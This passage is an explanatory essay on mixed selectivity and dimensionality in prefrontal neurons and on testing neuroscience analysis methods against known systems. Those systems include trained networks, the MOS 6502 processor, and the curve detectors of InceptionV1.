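Linear mixing adds nothing to what a decoder can do with pure neurons, but nonlinear mixing lets it sort the four conditions into two groups in more ways. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible groupings, because each condition can go into either group.

| Grouping | How many | Possible from *a* and *b* | Possible from *a*, *b* and *ab* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions together | 2 | 2 | 2 |
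| One condition against three | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| By *a* alone or *b* alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| By whether *a* and *b* match (XOR) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 14 | 16 |

A linear decoder can pick out red rightward dots by checking whether *a* + *b* exceeds 1. For XOR, it would need a weighted sum that is above the threshold in both matching conditions and below it in both mismatched ones. This is impossible because any weighted sum of *a* and *b* has the same average over the matching pair as over the mismatched pair. If a third neuron responds as *ab*, the decoder can read XOR from that neuron alone. The four conditions then lie at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any group of corners from the rest.

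XOR is common in tasks that seem to require PFC. For example, if a monkey has to look towards a light under one rule and away from it under another, the correct direction depends on whether the rule and the light's position match. The third neuron's response doesn't have to be exactly *ab*, because almost any nonlinear mixture of *a* and *b* will work. A cell that fires only for red rightward dots, for instance, responds as (1 + *a* + *b* + *ab*)/4, and subtracting the constant and the *a* and *b* terms leaves *ab*/4.

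The dimensionality of the representation is the number of independent directions that the conditions occupy, which here rises from 2 to 3. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that highly specialized neurons keep dimensionality low and so prevent a linear readout from producing many of the responses that depend on several variables. This argument assumes that the readout is linear. The third neuron would be less necessary if a downstream neuron could compute XOR on its own inputs, as some cells in slices of human cortex appear to do.

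### Remembering two objects in order

In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Earl Miller, Fusi and colleagues tested these ideas on 237 cells that Melissa Warden and Miller had recorded from the lateral PFC of two monkeys. On each trial the monkey saw two objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both objects and their order. In one task it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the other, the two objects reappeared among others, and the monkey looked at them in the order it had first seen them. The twelve possible sequences and two tasks gave 24 conditions.

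Rigotti and his colleagues asked whether the population carried information that a conventional analysis of single cells would miss. Such an analysis might compare a cell's average response over all trials of one task with its average over all trials of the other. The researchers altered the recorded responses to make these averages equal, which removed the cell's classical selectivity for the task but preserved differences that appeared only for particular sequences. They could still decode the task from the population, and the same was true of the objects.

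A task variable can play the same role as the coin in the coin-flip pair. If one neuron responds as *b* and another as *ab*, a decoder needs both to recover *a*, and no single weighted sum of their responses is enough. The decoder has to combine several weighted sums, for example by decoding the sequence and the task together. Unlike the coin, the task variable is set by the experimenter, who can therefore match trials recorded on different days.

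To measure dimensionality, Rigotti and his colleagues estimated how many of the 2²⁴ (about 17 million) ways of dividing the 24 conditions into two groups a linear decoder could make. They based the estimate on a sample of these groupings. The responses of cells with pure selectivity or linear mixing could occupy at most 7 independent directions, one for the task type and three for the identity of each of the two objects. With 24 conditions, the maximum possible is 23, and the recorded responses came close to it.

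When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality fell sharply. The objects' identities could still be decoded about as well as on correct trials, so the monkeys had apparently not just forgotten them. The main change was that the nonlinear part of the mixing weakened. This is the study's best evidence that the monkeys use the high dimensionality, but it is a correlation, and a lapse of attention might disrupt the nonlinear responses and separately cause the mistake.

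Nonlinear mixing is easy to produce, so its presence alone doesn't show that learning created it. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated a network with fixed random connections, and 99.9% of its 1,000 units had mixed selectivity. But Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that models with random inputs only partly explained the mixing in Warden and Miller's PFC recordings. Rewiring the model with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, brought it closer to the data.

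Physiologists also disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* treats nonlinear mixing as the usual form of mixed selectivity and linear mixing as marginal. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only a limited amount of nonlinear mixing in either area. Some of the disagreement could come from differences between the experiments rather than between the brains. A weak interaction between two variables takes many trials to detect, and a monkey may not need such an interaction to do a simple task.

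### Choosing by colour or by motion

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, used a task much like the invented example with coloured dots. Two macaques saw moving dots like those in the MT experiments, except that most were one colour, red or green. The shape and colour of a central point signalled whether to judge motion or colour on that trial, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The experimenters recorded in and around the frontal eye field, a part of PFC involved in eye movements.

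A common theory was that the brain filters out irrelevant information in the sensory areas, before it reaches PFC. This was hard to test with single prefrontal cells, because they responded to motion, colour, context and the coming choice all at once. So Mante and colleagues pooled 388 single units and 1,014 multi-units (clusters of cells they couldn't separate), mostly from different sessions, and analysed them as a population. They kept the 12 directions of the state space in which activity varied most, then used regression to find four axes at right angles, one for each variable.

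Evidence for a choice moved the population activity gradually along the choice axis, while motion and colour moved it along their own axes. The irrelevant feature moved the activity almost as far as the relevant one. In one monkey, strong motion that the animal was supposed to ignore moved the activity further along the motion axis than moderate motion it was supposed to judge, yet only the moderate motion had much effect on its choice. This is hard to explain if the irrelevant input is filtered out before it reaches PFC. The axes also pointed in much the same directions in both contexts, which ruled out the idea that PFC selects an input by turning that input's axis towards the choice axis.

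The researchers then trained an artificial recurrent network, whose units feed back on one another, to do the task and examined how it worked. In each context, the network's activity could settle along a line of states, called a line attractor, and its position on the line recorded the evidence so far. A pulse of input pushed the activity off the line. Another direction, the selection vector, changed with the context and determined where on the line the activity returned.

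Suppose the state has coordinates (choice, motion, colour) and the line attractor is the choice axis. A motion pulse moves the state by (1, 1, 0) and a colour pulse moves it by (1, 0, 1), so both push equally far towards a choice. If the selection vector **s** is scaled so that its choice component is 1, the activity settles at **s** · pulse on the choice axis.

| | **s** | Motion pulse settles at | Colour pulse settles at |
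|---|---|---|---|
| Judge motion | (1, 1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| Judge colour | (1, −1, 1) | 0 | 2 |

The network's internal connections double the effect of the relevant pulse and undo the effect of the irrelevant one. This selection requires no change to the inputs or the choice axis, and no single unit performs it.

It is less certain that monkeys do it this way. The motion results agreed in both animals, but in the second monkey the colour signal already looked much like a choice signal, and Mante and colleagues say they can neither accept nor reject early filtering of colour there. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted simpler models to the responses and found that two mechanisms did equally well, one in which context changes the recurrent dynamics and one in which it subtly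 changes the inputs. The four axes are also a simplification. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found that the code for each variable spans several dimensions, and that an early phase of accumulation gives way to rotation.

These results and Rigotti's can both be right, because a population can have strong linear axes and many weaker nonlinear ones. Rigotti's study found nearly as many dimensions as the task allowed. This one described the population with four, but it deliberately looked for a few directions that matched the task variables, and regression on separate variables finds the linear part of the mixing.

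### Functional groups or random mixing

Mixed neurons might still fall into groups, and Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, treat this as a separate question from whether neurons mix variables. If 100 neurons respond as (*a* + *b*)/√2 and another 100 as (*a* − *b*)/√2, every neuron is mixed, but there are two clear groups. If 200 neurons instead respond as *a* cos φ + *b* sin φ, with φ spread evenly around the circle, there are no groups, and some of the neurons are nearly pure. In both populations, the four conditions lie at the corners of the same square, with sides of 20 units, so only the neurons' tuning can show whether there are groups.

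David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland reported in 2014 that they could find no distinct groups of cells in the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions about sights and sounds. The cells' combinations of selectivity looked like random draws, and the researchers called the population category-free. In 2019 Junya Hirokawa, Adam Kepecs and colleagues did find distinct groups in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe concerned with value. The groups tracked decision variables such as confidence and the value of the expected reward. Cells that send fibres to the striatum, a deeper brain structure, were concentrated in one group. This is a good reason to take the groups seriously, because although a clustering program will divide almost any data into clusters, the clustering didn't use information about where the cells' fibres go.

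The two teams studied different areas and used different tasks and statistics, so both could be right. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Liam Paninski of Columbia also raises the sampling bias familiar from V1, because a single electrode can overlook quieter cells, which respond to a range of stimuli.

### One task across the mouse cortex

A fairer comparison needs the same task and the same analysis in every area. The recordings for one come from *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (International Brain Laboratory, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), for which twelve laboratories trained mice to turn a wheel that moved an image from one side of a screen to the centre. The image appeared on the left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials and on the right 80% of the time in others, so a mouse could do better by learning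 which side to expect. *Brain wide representations of prior information in mouse decision making* (2025) found this expectation in at least 20% to 30% of brain regions, from the primary visual cortex to motor areas, so finding it in a cell doesn't show that the cell belongs to a decision area.

Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, used these data to look for functional groups of neurons in 43 regions of the cortex. They fitted the activity of 13,733 neurons with eight variables, including the side of the image, the mouse's choice, the reward and whisker movements, which gave each neuron a profile of eight numbers. They clustered the profiles from each region, then did the same with artificial profiles that had the same averages and correlations but no groups. A region counted as categorical only if the real clusters were tighter than the artificial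 ones.

Posani and colleagues found distinct clusters of response profiles only in primary sensory areas. Elsewhere the profiles varied continuously, although neurons from different regions differed on average. Dimensionality rose from sensory to cognitive areas when they measured it by the spread of activity across directions. When they measured it by the number of groupings a linear decoder could make, every region was above 90% of the maximum. The title of the version that *Nature* published in 2026 replaces "always high-dimensional" with "highly separable", which describes the decoder result more exactly.

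The lack of clusters doesn't quite establish the conclusion in the Zuckerman Institute's announcement that most neurons are generalists, since the invented population spread around the circle has no clusters but includes some nearly pure neurons. The fitted model also explained only about 16% of the variance in an average neuron's activity, and the analysis left out neurons that the model fit poorly. Clusters might appear with variables that the analysis didn't include, or in a more demanding task. Fusi told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in a more emotional, real-world situation.

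The evidence for a trend along the cortex is weaker than the evidence that groups are rare. *Spatially distributed and regionally unbound cellular resolution brain-wide processing loops in mice*, a 2025 preprint, found no clear correlation between how specialized a region's cells were and the region's place in the cortical hierarchy. In monkeys sorting shapes, colours and motions into categories, dimensionality fell towards PFC, where the categories were clearest. A task in which many stimuli require the same answer may favour a simpler representation in PFC.

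### The cost of high dimensionality

A decoder that can make every grouping may generalize badly. Return to the neurons *a*, *b* and *ab*, and multiply the third one's response by a strength *g*. Fit a decoder for motion using only red dots, where *b* = +1. The best weights point from one training condition to the other, so they are proportional to (1, 0, *g*), and the output is

$$a + g\,(g\,ab) = a\,(1 + g^2 b)$$

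Then test the same decoder on green dots, where *b* = −1.

| Strength *g* | Output for red dots | Output for green dots | Separation for XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | ±1.25 | ±0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | ±2 | 0 | 2 |

Without a nonlinear neuron, a linear decoder trained on red dots works perfectly on green ones, but it can't decode XOR. With a full-strength nonlinear neuron, XOR is easy to decode, but training on red dots doesn't transfer to green ones because the four conditions lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, all equally far apart. At half strength, the decoder can do both, but with a smaller margin for noise.

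Brains may use a representation like the one in the middle row. In 2020 Silvia Bernardi, Fusi, Daniel Salzman and colleagues reported recordings from the PFC and hippocampus of monkeys that had to infer which of two sets of rules applied. As in the example, they fitted decoders on some conditions and tested them on others. The decoders generalized for several variables, including the set of rules, even though most of the possible groupings of conditions could also be decoded from the same populations. In the 2024 study of number comparison, prefrontal activity first encoded the numbers in detail, mixed with their order. Later in the same trial it shifted to a low-dimensional code for "same" or "different" that generalized to number pairs not used to fit the decoder.

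## Single-unit methods applied to systems whose workings are known

Physiologists still disagree about whether motor cortex generates its own rotations and whether prefrontal neurons fall into groups, partly because they have no known answer to check their results against. One way around this is to use the same methods on a machine or trained network that someone already understands. If a method gives a misleading account of that system, a similar result from a brain needs more support. An accurate account is less informative, because the brain may lack whatever made the method work on the known system.

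Engineers know what every part of a processor is for, whereas researchers who train a network know its task and all its connections but still have to work out how those connections perform it.

### A network that infers shape from shading

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a small network to work out how a surface curves from its shading. At any point, a surface has two principal curvatures, the largest and the smallest, in directions at right angles to each other. A cylinder, for example, curves around its circumference and is flat along its length. The task is difficult because shading also depends on where the light comes from.

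A chapter in the Society for Neuroscience's *1987 Short Course on Computational Neuroscience* (1987) describes the network in detail. The network has three layers. The 122 input units have round fields with opposing centres and surrounds, like cells in the retina and thalamus; half are on-centre and half off-centre. They connect to 27 hidden units, which connect to 24 output units. Each output unit is broadly tuned to both the direction and the size of a curvature, so the output is a distributed code.

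Lehky and Sejnowski generated 2,000 images of matte curved surfaces that varied in curvature, direction, position and lighting. The network started with small random connection strengths. After each image, back-propagation compared the outputs with the correct values and slightly changed every connection to reduce the error. After about 40,000 image presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values. The problem was somewhat simplified, since the light always came from above and the two curvatures always had the same sign.

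Lehky and Sejnowski trained their network only to measure curvature, but most of its hidden units developed elongated excitatory and inhibitory regions, much like those of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells. The output units responded to a bar at their preferred angle anywhere in their fields, as complex cells do, because they combined hidden units that preferred the same angle but had these regions in different positions. Like hypercomplex cells, they also responded less to long bars. An experimenter who tested this network with bars would probably have called it an edge detector.

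Striped fields suit this task because brightness changes across a cylinder but not along it, so a striped field aligned with the cylinder can measure how quickly the brightness changes. The Society for Neuroscience chapter also points out that object boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in visual cortex respond best to bars and edges. These cells also respond weakly to gradual shading, and those responses could carry information about curvature.

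### What a unit drives

To find out what the hidden units contributed, Lehky and Sejnowski looked at their connections to the output layer. If *x*ᵢ is the activity of input unit *i*, the activity of hidden unit *j* and of output unit *k* are

$$h_j = g\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j\Big), \qquad o_k = g\Big(\sum_j v_{kj}h_j + c_k\Big)$$

where *g* is an S-shaped function and *b* and *c* set each unit's threshold. The weights *w* into hidden unit *j* determine its receptive field. The weights *v* out of it are what Lehky and Sejnowski called its projective field. Since *v* doesn't appear in the first equation, no experiment that only shows images and records *h*ⱼ can reveal it.

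Suppose two hidden units have identical receptive fields. One excites the output units for surfaces curving at 30° and inhibits those for 120°. The other inhibits all the output units for convex surfaces, whatever their direction. The two units have the same tuning curve for every possible stimulus, but one helps determine the direction of curvature and the other helps determine whether the surface is convex.

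Some units in the trained network had outputs that distinguished the direction of greatest curvature, with little preference for its size or sign, and others did the reverse. A few units with round fields seemed to carry information about the ratio of the two curvatures. The network developed the same three types when training started from different random connections. It needed only about 20 hidden units for full accuracy, and the extra ones ended up with no useful connections. Some of the remaining units had irregular fields, and according to the chapter, combinations of them might carry information that isn't apparent in any one.

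None of this shows that V1 computes curvature. Training for sparse activity also produces oriented fields, so they are compatible with several purposes. The projective field is also easier to interpret in this network than in a brain, because Lehky and Sejnowski chose what each output unit stands for. A physiologist who traces a V1 cell's connections reaches other cells whose purpose is uncertain. As a practical experiment, Lehky and Sejnowski suggested testing V1 cells with shaded, curved surfaces.

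### Eye position and the parietal cortex

In the same year, David Zipser and Richard Andersen used a similar comparison to support an explanation of real neurons. The question was how the brain locates an object relative to the head. The image on the retina moves whenever the eyes do, so the brain has to combine two quantities:

$$\text{direction from the head} = \text{position on the retina} + \text{direction of gaze}$$

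If the eyes are turned 20° to the right, an object 10° to the right of where they are pointing is 30° to the right of where the head is pointing. Damage to the posterior parietal cortex leaves people and monkeys unable to reach accurately for things they can see, which suggests that this area is involved in combining these angles.

Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, describe recordings from area 7a in that region. Monkeys looked at each of nine points while a light flashed at the same place on the retina. If a cell responded to a fixed direction from the head, its receptive field should have shifted on the retina when the eyes moved. Instead, the field stayed where it was and the response became stronger or weaker. They described this with a product,

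$$A = G(e_x, e_y)\; W(r_x, r_y)$$

where *W* is the response to the light's position on the retina and *G* is a gain set by the direction of gaze. For many cells, the gain was roughly a sloping plane, rising steadily as the monkey looked in one direction. They had never found a cell that responded to one direction from the head regardless of gaze.

The population can still supply that direction. Suppose that two cells have the same receptive field, and that their responses to a light there are *P* = (10 + 0.25*e*)*W* and *Q* = (10 − 0.25*e*)*W*, where *e* is the horizontal direction of gaze in degrees. Then

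$$e = 40 \times \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

With *e* = 20 and *W* = 1, the cells fire 15 and 5 spikes per second, and the formula gives an eye position of 20°. It gives the same result if a fainter light halves both rates, which neither cell's rate could do alone. Cells with receptive fields elsewhere show where the light fell on the retina, and adding that position to the eye position gives the light's direction from the head.

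Zipser and Andersen then trained a network to add retinal position and eye position. Its inputs were a 10 by 10 grid of retinal units and four eye-position units, and its outputs gave direction relative to the head. After about 1,000 training trials the error fell to 8°, the spacing of the retinal inputs, and with more training it almost vanished. The hidden units had large receptive fields that stayed fixed on the retina, and their responses varied roughly linearly with gaze angle. Their spontaneous activity also changed with gaze, as it does in many of the real cells.

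The trained network found direction from the head without having a separate unit for each direction. This made sense of cells in area 7a that had seemed incomplete to anyone expecting such units. Andersen (1993) later wrote that the representation is distributed within the area, and that an observer can recover the direction by examining several neurons together.

The match was only partial. Zipser wrote that the hidden units could account for the properties of about half the neurons in the area. The network never produced the peaked gain fields found in 22% of the recorded cells. Andersen and Zipser compared the receptive fields by eye and noted that the most complicated real ones looked like those of an untrained network, so training can't explain them. They also had to train the network in different ways, sometimes fixing the thresholds and sometimes changing the form of the output, to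 reproduce the range of variation in spontaneous activity.

In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan obtained similar units with a form of reinforcement learning instead of back-propagation, which most physiologists considered implausible in a brain. So the details of the learning rule don't seem to matter much. But similar units don't prove a similar task, as the shading network shows. The argument for area 7a is stronger mainly because the lesions had already suggested what the area does.

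### A processor running video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a system whose workings are fully known, the MOS 6502 processor from the 1970s. A nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502 under a microscope, traced the connections between its 3,510 main transistors and written a simulator that reproduces the state of every one. Jonas and Kording ran the first ten seconds of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour.

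Electrical engineering students learn how a microprocessor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses the result to control circuits that store numbers (registers) or add them. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders make up the arithmetic unit. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard methods from neuroscience would produce a similar description.

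They started with lesions. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one too many.) No transistor is specialized for a game, though an experimenter might conclude from the second row that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors. Each transistor in that row helps carry out some simple operation that presumably only one game needed while starting up. Testing a fourth game would probably have produced a different list.

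To measure tuning, Jonas and Kording counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the latest point drawn on the screen. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned. Some had a single peak, like a typical sensory neuron, and others had more complicated curves. But Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five transistors they illustrated was directly involved in setting brightness. The tuning probably arose because the stages of the game differ both in brightness and in how they use the processor.

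### Population methods on the same processor

Methods that combine many transistors did little better. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were very weakly correlated, which suggested that they worked independently. But when Jonas and Kording shuffled the data to make the transistors independent, the number active at once no longer matched the recordings. Physiologists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation in the retina and have hoped to learn from it how the cells interact, but the chip produced it with very simple interactions.

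Averaging activity over a region of the chip gave signals that resembled recordings from large groups of neurons, including rhythms that differed by region. These rhythms were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also used a method called Granger causality to test whether past activity in one region helped predict activity in another. The results correctly indicated that the instruction decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. They did not show the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* they wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

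Finally, they used all 3,510 transistors at once. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates a table of activity *X*, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, as

$$X \approx WH$$

with no negative numbers in *W* or *H*. The rows of *H* are a few patterns over time, and *W* gives the share of each pattern in each transistor. With six patterns, a number they chose because it gave the most interpretable result, some closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and the processor needs them. But knowing that it has a clock does not explain how it adds two numbers or carries out an instruction.

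A one-bit adder shows what such methods can miss. It takes three binary inputs, one digit from each number and one carried from the previous column. Its sum output is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and its carry output is 1 if at least two are. If the inputs are random and independent, the sum output is 1 half the time whatever the value of any one input. Its tuning to each input is therefore flat, as in the coin-flip pair, and so is its tuning to any two inputs together. The carry output has a correlation of 0.5 with each input. An experimenter looking at these tuning curves would see one moderately tuned unit and one apparently unresponsive unit, and would not recognize an adder. A linear decoder fitted to the three inputs couldn't predict the sum output at all.

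Jonas and Kording acknowledged that their dimensionality reduction was linear and did not account for the chip's hierarchy. They thought better methods might reveal more, but that more data would not help because their data were already complete.

### Is a processor a fair test?

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Sejnowski called the comparison between the chip and the brain "provocative, but misleading", although his own shading network had shown how receptive fields can mislead. Brains are highly redundant and vary from one occasion to the next, while a processor is meant to respond the same way every time. Engineers designed the chip, and it is fragile because it carries out instructions largely one after another using the same few circuits. Breaking one transistor stopped all three games in 44% of cases, whereas losing one cortical neuron usually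 has no noticeable effect.

Jonas and Kording agreed that generalizing from processors to brains requires caution, but argued that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, no noise and far fewer parts, and the experimenter can record and alter all of them. Redundancy in brains doesn't make lesion studies easier to interpret, since a brain that compensates for damage can hide what the damaged part did. Some simple nervous systems are also fragile, and removing a single neuron from a worm or a fly can noticeably change its behaviour.

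The games are a more serious weakness, because nobody was playing them and the simulation covered little more than their startup. Jonas and Kording replied that laboratory tasks for animals also engage many processes at once, and that neuroscientists can't make a brain repeat one operation in isolation. But with a processor, they could have written a program that only adds numbers, and they accepted that lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled the code.

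Jonas and Kording's tuning experiment also differs from the one that worked in V1. Hubel and Wiesel chose the angle of each bar, so other properties didn't have to change with it. Jonas and Kording plotted activity against the brightness of a picture the game was producing. This is closer to recording from motor cortex during reaching, where direction, speed and muscle force vary together. Their result is therefore a stronger warning about variables an experimenter only observes than about stimuli an experimenter controls.

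How well the methods did also depends on the standard of success. They identified clocks, a read-write signal and some true connections between modules. Jonas and Kording judged these findings against the full explanation given in an engineering course, but had no numerical score for how much of that explanation a method recovered.

### Later tests with known answers

More recent tests have mostly used artificial networks. Researchers commonly compare deep networks with brain recordings. In 2023 Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung made the same kind of comparison with a known network in place of the brain, to check whether the usual similarity scores would identify the matching network. The results were inconsistent and depended heavily on other choices, such as which images they used. A deep network that predicts V1 well may therefore be built quite differently from V1.

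Population analyses can also overrepresent simple features. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Katherine Hermann trained networks to output several features of an input. Simple features accounted for much more of the variance in activity than complicated ones, even when the networks output both equally accurately. If one feature moves the population's activity by 10 units and another moves it by 2 in a perpendicular direction, the first accounts for 96% of their combined variance. An analysis that keeps only the largest directions would drop the second, even though the network's outputs may depend equally on both.

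In a 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues showed that this bias affects several standard analyses, including comparisons of representational geometry. They also gave an extreme example from cryptography, where a computer can calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version uses single digits and keeps only the last digit of every sum. Adding the secret keys 8 and 5 to 3 and 4 encrypts them as 1 and 9. The computer adds these and gets 0. Someone who knows the keys can subtract their total, 13, from 0 and add 10s until the result is a single digit, which gives 7. The computer has added 3 and 4, but without the keys, nothing in its activity is related to those numbers.

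Such tests also matter to people studying language models, who use many of the same methods. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that linear probes, decoders fitted to a network's internal activity, are essentially equivalent to a method long used on brain scans. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that successes in explaining networks may be cherry-picked and lack broader evaluation.

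One remedy is to build networks with known mechanisms. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, which converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. These weights look unlike those of trained networks, so in 2024 Rohan Gupta and colleagues trained more realistic networks to implement specified circuits. Aaron Mueller and colleagues included one of these in a 2025 benchmark, alongside ordinary language models whose true circuits nobody knows.

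In the part of the benchmark about finding where a model represents a particular variable, the best method required researchers to specify the variable. It searches for directions across many units that carry the variable, and tests them by changing the activity along those directions. Jonas and Kording had similarly suggested that someone who already knew the processor contained adders could have searched for them. Such a search helps only if the researcher has guessed the right variable.

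## Reading the units of trained vision networks

A network trained to recognise photographs comes with no engineer's description of how it works, but it is otherwise an ideal subject for a physiologist. An experimenter can record all its units at once, including the kind of quiet cells that an electrode can miss in a brain. The experimenter can also read the strength of every connection, alter any of them and run the same image again. The same image normally produces the same response, so a tuning curve doesn't require averaging over repeated trials.

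Much of the detailed work concerns InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Google researchers introduced in 2014. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories from the ImageNet collection. Because it is convolutional, each unit has identical copies at many positions across the image. A unit takes a weighted sum of the activity of units in the layer below, then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a step called ReLU. Experimenters can inspect every weight and every unit's activity, but they still have to choose the images and decide whether single units are the right things to describe.

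### Three ways to label a unit

The simplest way to study a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that excite the unit most. These can differ from the photographs that excite it moderately, so Gorton (2024) sampled photographs from ten equal ranges between zero and the highest response in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*.

Feature visualization makes a new image instead. It starts from noise and repeatedly changes every pixel in the direction that raises the unit's activity *a*:

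$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x_k)$$

Here *x* is the image, the gradient ∇ₓ*a* gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the unit's activation *a*, and η sets the size of the step. The result is usually fine-grained noise without further constraints, so researchers add them, for example by requiring that the image still excite the unit after a small shift. Physiologists can't compute this gradient for a living cell.

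Network Dissection, which David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues published in 2017, automates the labelling. They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to nearly 1,200 concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. For each unit, they selected the places where its activity was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the marked pixels:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in either region}}$$

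If the unit's region covers 400 pixels, the concept's covers 300 and they share 200, the two regions together cover 500 pixels and the score is 200/500, or 0.4. Bau and colleagues totalled the pixels over the whole collection and counted any score above 0.04 as a match, which is a lenient threshold.

This method can find only the concepts on its list. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of InceptionV1 units that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other. They probably help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Researchers had not predicted these units and found them only by studying the network, so a list of concepts written in advance would probably have left them out.

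### Ten curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies ten units in an early layer called 3b. According to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), these units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own preferred orientation. Hardly anyone doubts that networks contain edge detectors, but many researchers doubted that units respond to meaningful things such as ears or faces. Curves are slightly more complex than edges, and they are easy to draw. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten units, but spent months.

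Feature visualization produced a curve every time, even when the researchers optimized for varied pictures. If a unit had responded equally strongly to something else, the varied pictures would probably have shown it.

Photographs were a harder test. Many of the photographs that most excite one unit, 3b:379, show clocks, so an experimenter might have called it a clock detector. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's responses, into curves at about the right angle, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle, and images without a curve. These labels matched the responses well, and nearly all the images that strongly excited the unit showed curves.

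Unit 3b:379 is silent in 89% of cases, and its responses are usually weak, often to images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. The researchers therefore weighted each response by its size. If a unit gives a response of 1 to each of 90 unrelated images and 10 to each of 10 curves, curves make up only a tenth of the images that excite it but supply 53% of its total activity (100 of 190). For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55%.

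The true share is probably higher. Before the ReLU step, a unit's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs, so one can calculate exactly how much each unit in the layer below contributed. When the researchers traced these contributions, they found faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and no longer trusted what he saw.

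Cammarata and colleagues then measured tuning curves, much as Hubel and Wiesel had done with bars. As they rotated a photograph, one unit's response fell and the next unit's rose. Drawn curves excited the units more than photographs did, producing responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average. Colour and brightness made little difference. A sharp angle excited a unit somewhat if one side of the angle ran along the unit's preferred curve, and rounding the corner increased the response. The tuning was fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

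### Building the detectors by hand

Hubel and Wiesel could only infer the wiring behind orientation tuning, but researchers can read the connections in InceptionV1 directly. The layer below 3b contains cruder curve detectors, and a 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each of them to each curve detector in 3b. The positive weights in the grid lie along a curve when the two detectors prefer similar orientations, and the weights along the curve are negative when they prefer opposite orientations. The detector in 3b is therefore most active when many short pieces of curve line up along one arc.

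Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights of a small network by hand. Its artificial curve detectors responded much like the real ones across a range of radii and orientations. According to Rohin Shah in the *Alignment Newsletter*, the network had around 50,000 parameters and could not handle colours and textures as the original does. The researchers could set so many weights by hand largely because the ten detectors are nearly rotated copies of one another, so one circuit explains them all.

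No physiologist has been able to test a wiring diagram of the visual cortex this way. The experiment shows that the proposed wiring is enough to produce the tuning, but Olah and colleagues acknowledge that many of the smaller original weights remain unexplained.

### Units that respond to cats and cars

Other units in InceptionV1 are much harder to label. One of them, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization shows whiskers, fur and shiny metal separately, so the unit is polysemantic rather than a detector of some subtle property that cats and cars share.

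Olah and colleagues traced how such mixing can arise. A unit in layer 4c responds to cars, with windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In an example of superposition, the next layer spreads the car signal over several units that respond mainly to dogs instead of keeping a dedicated car unit. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers can usually tell which of them produced the activity.

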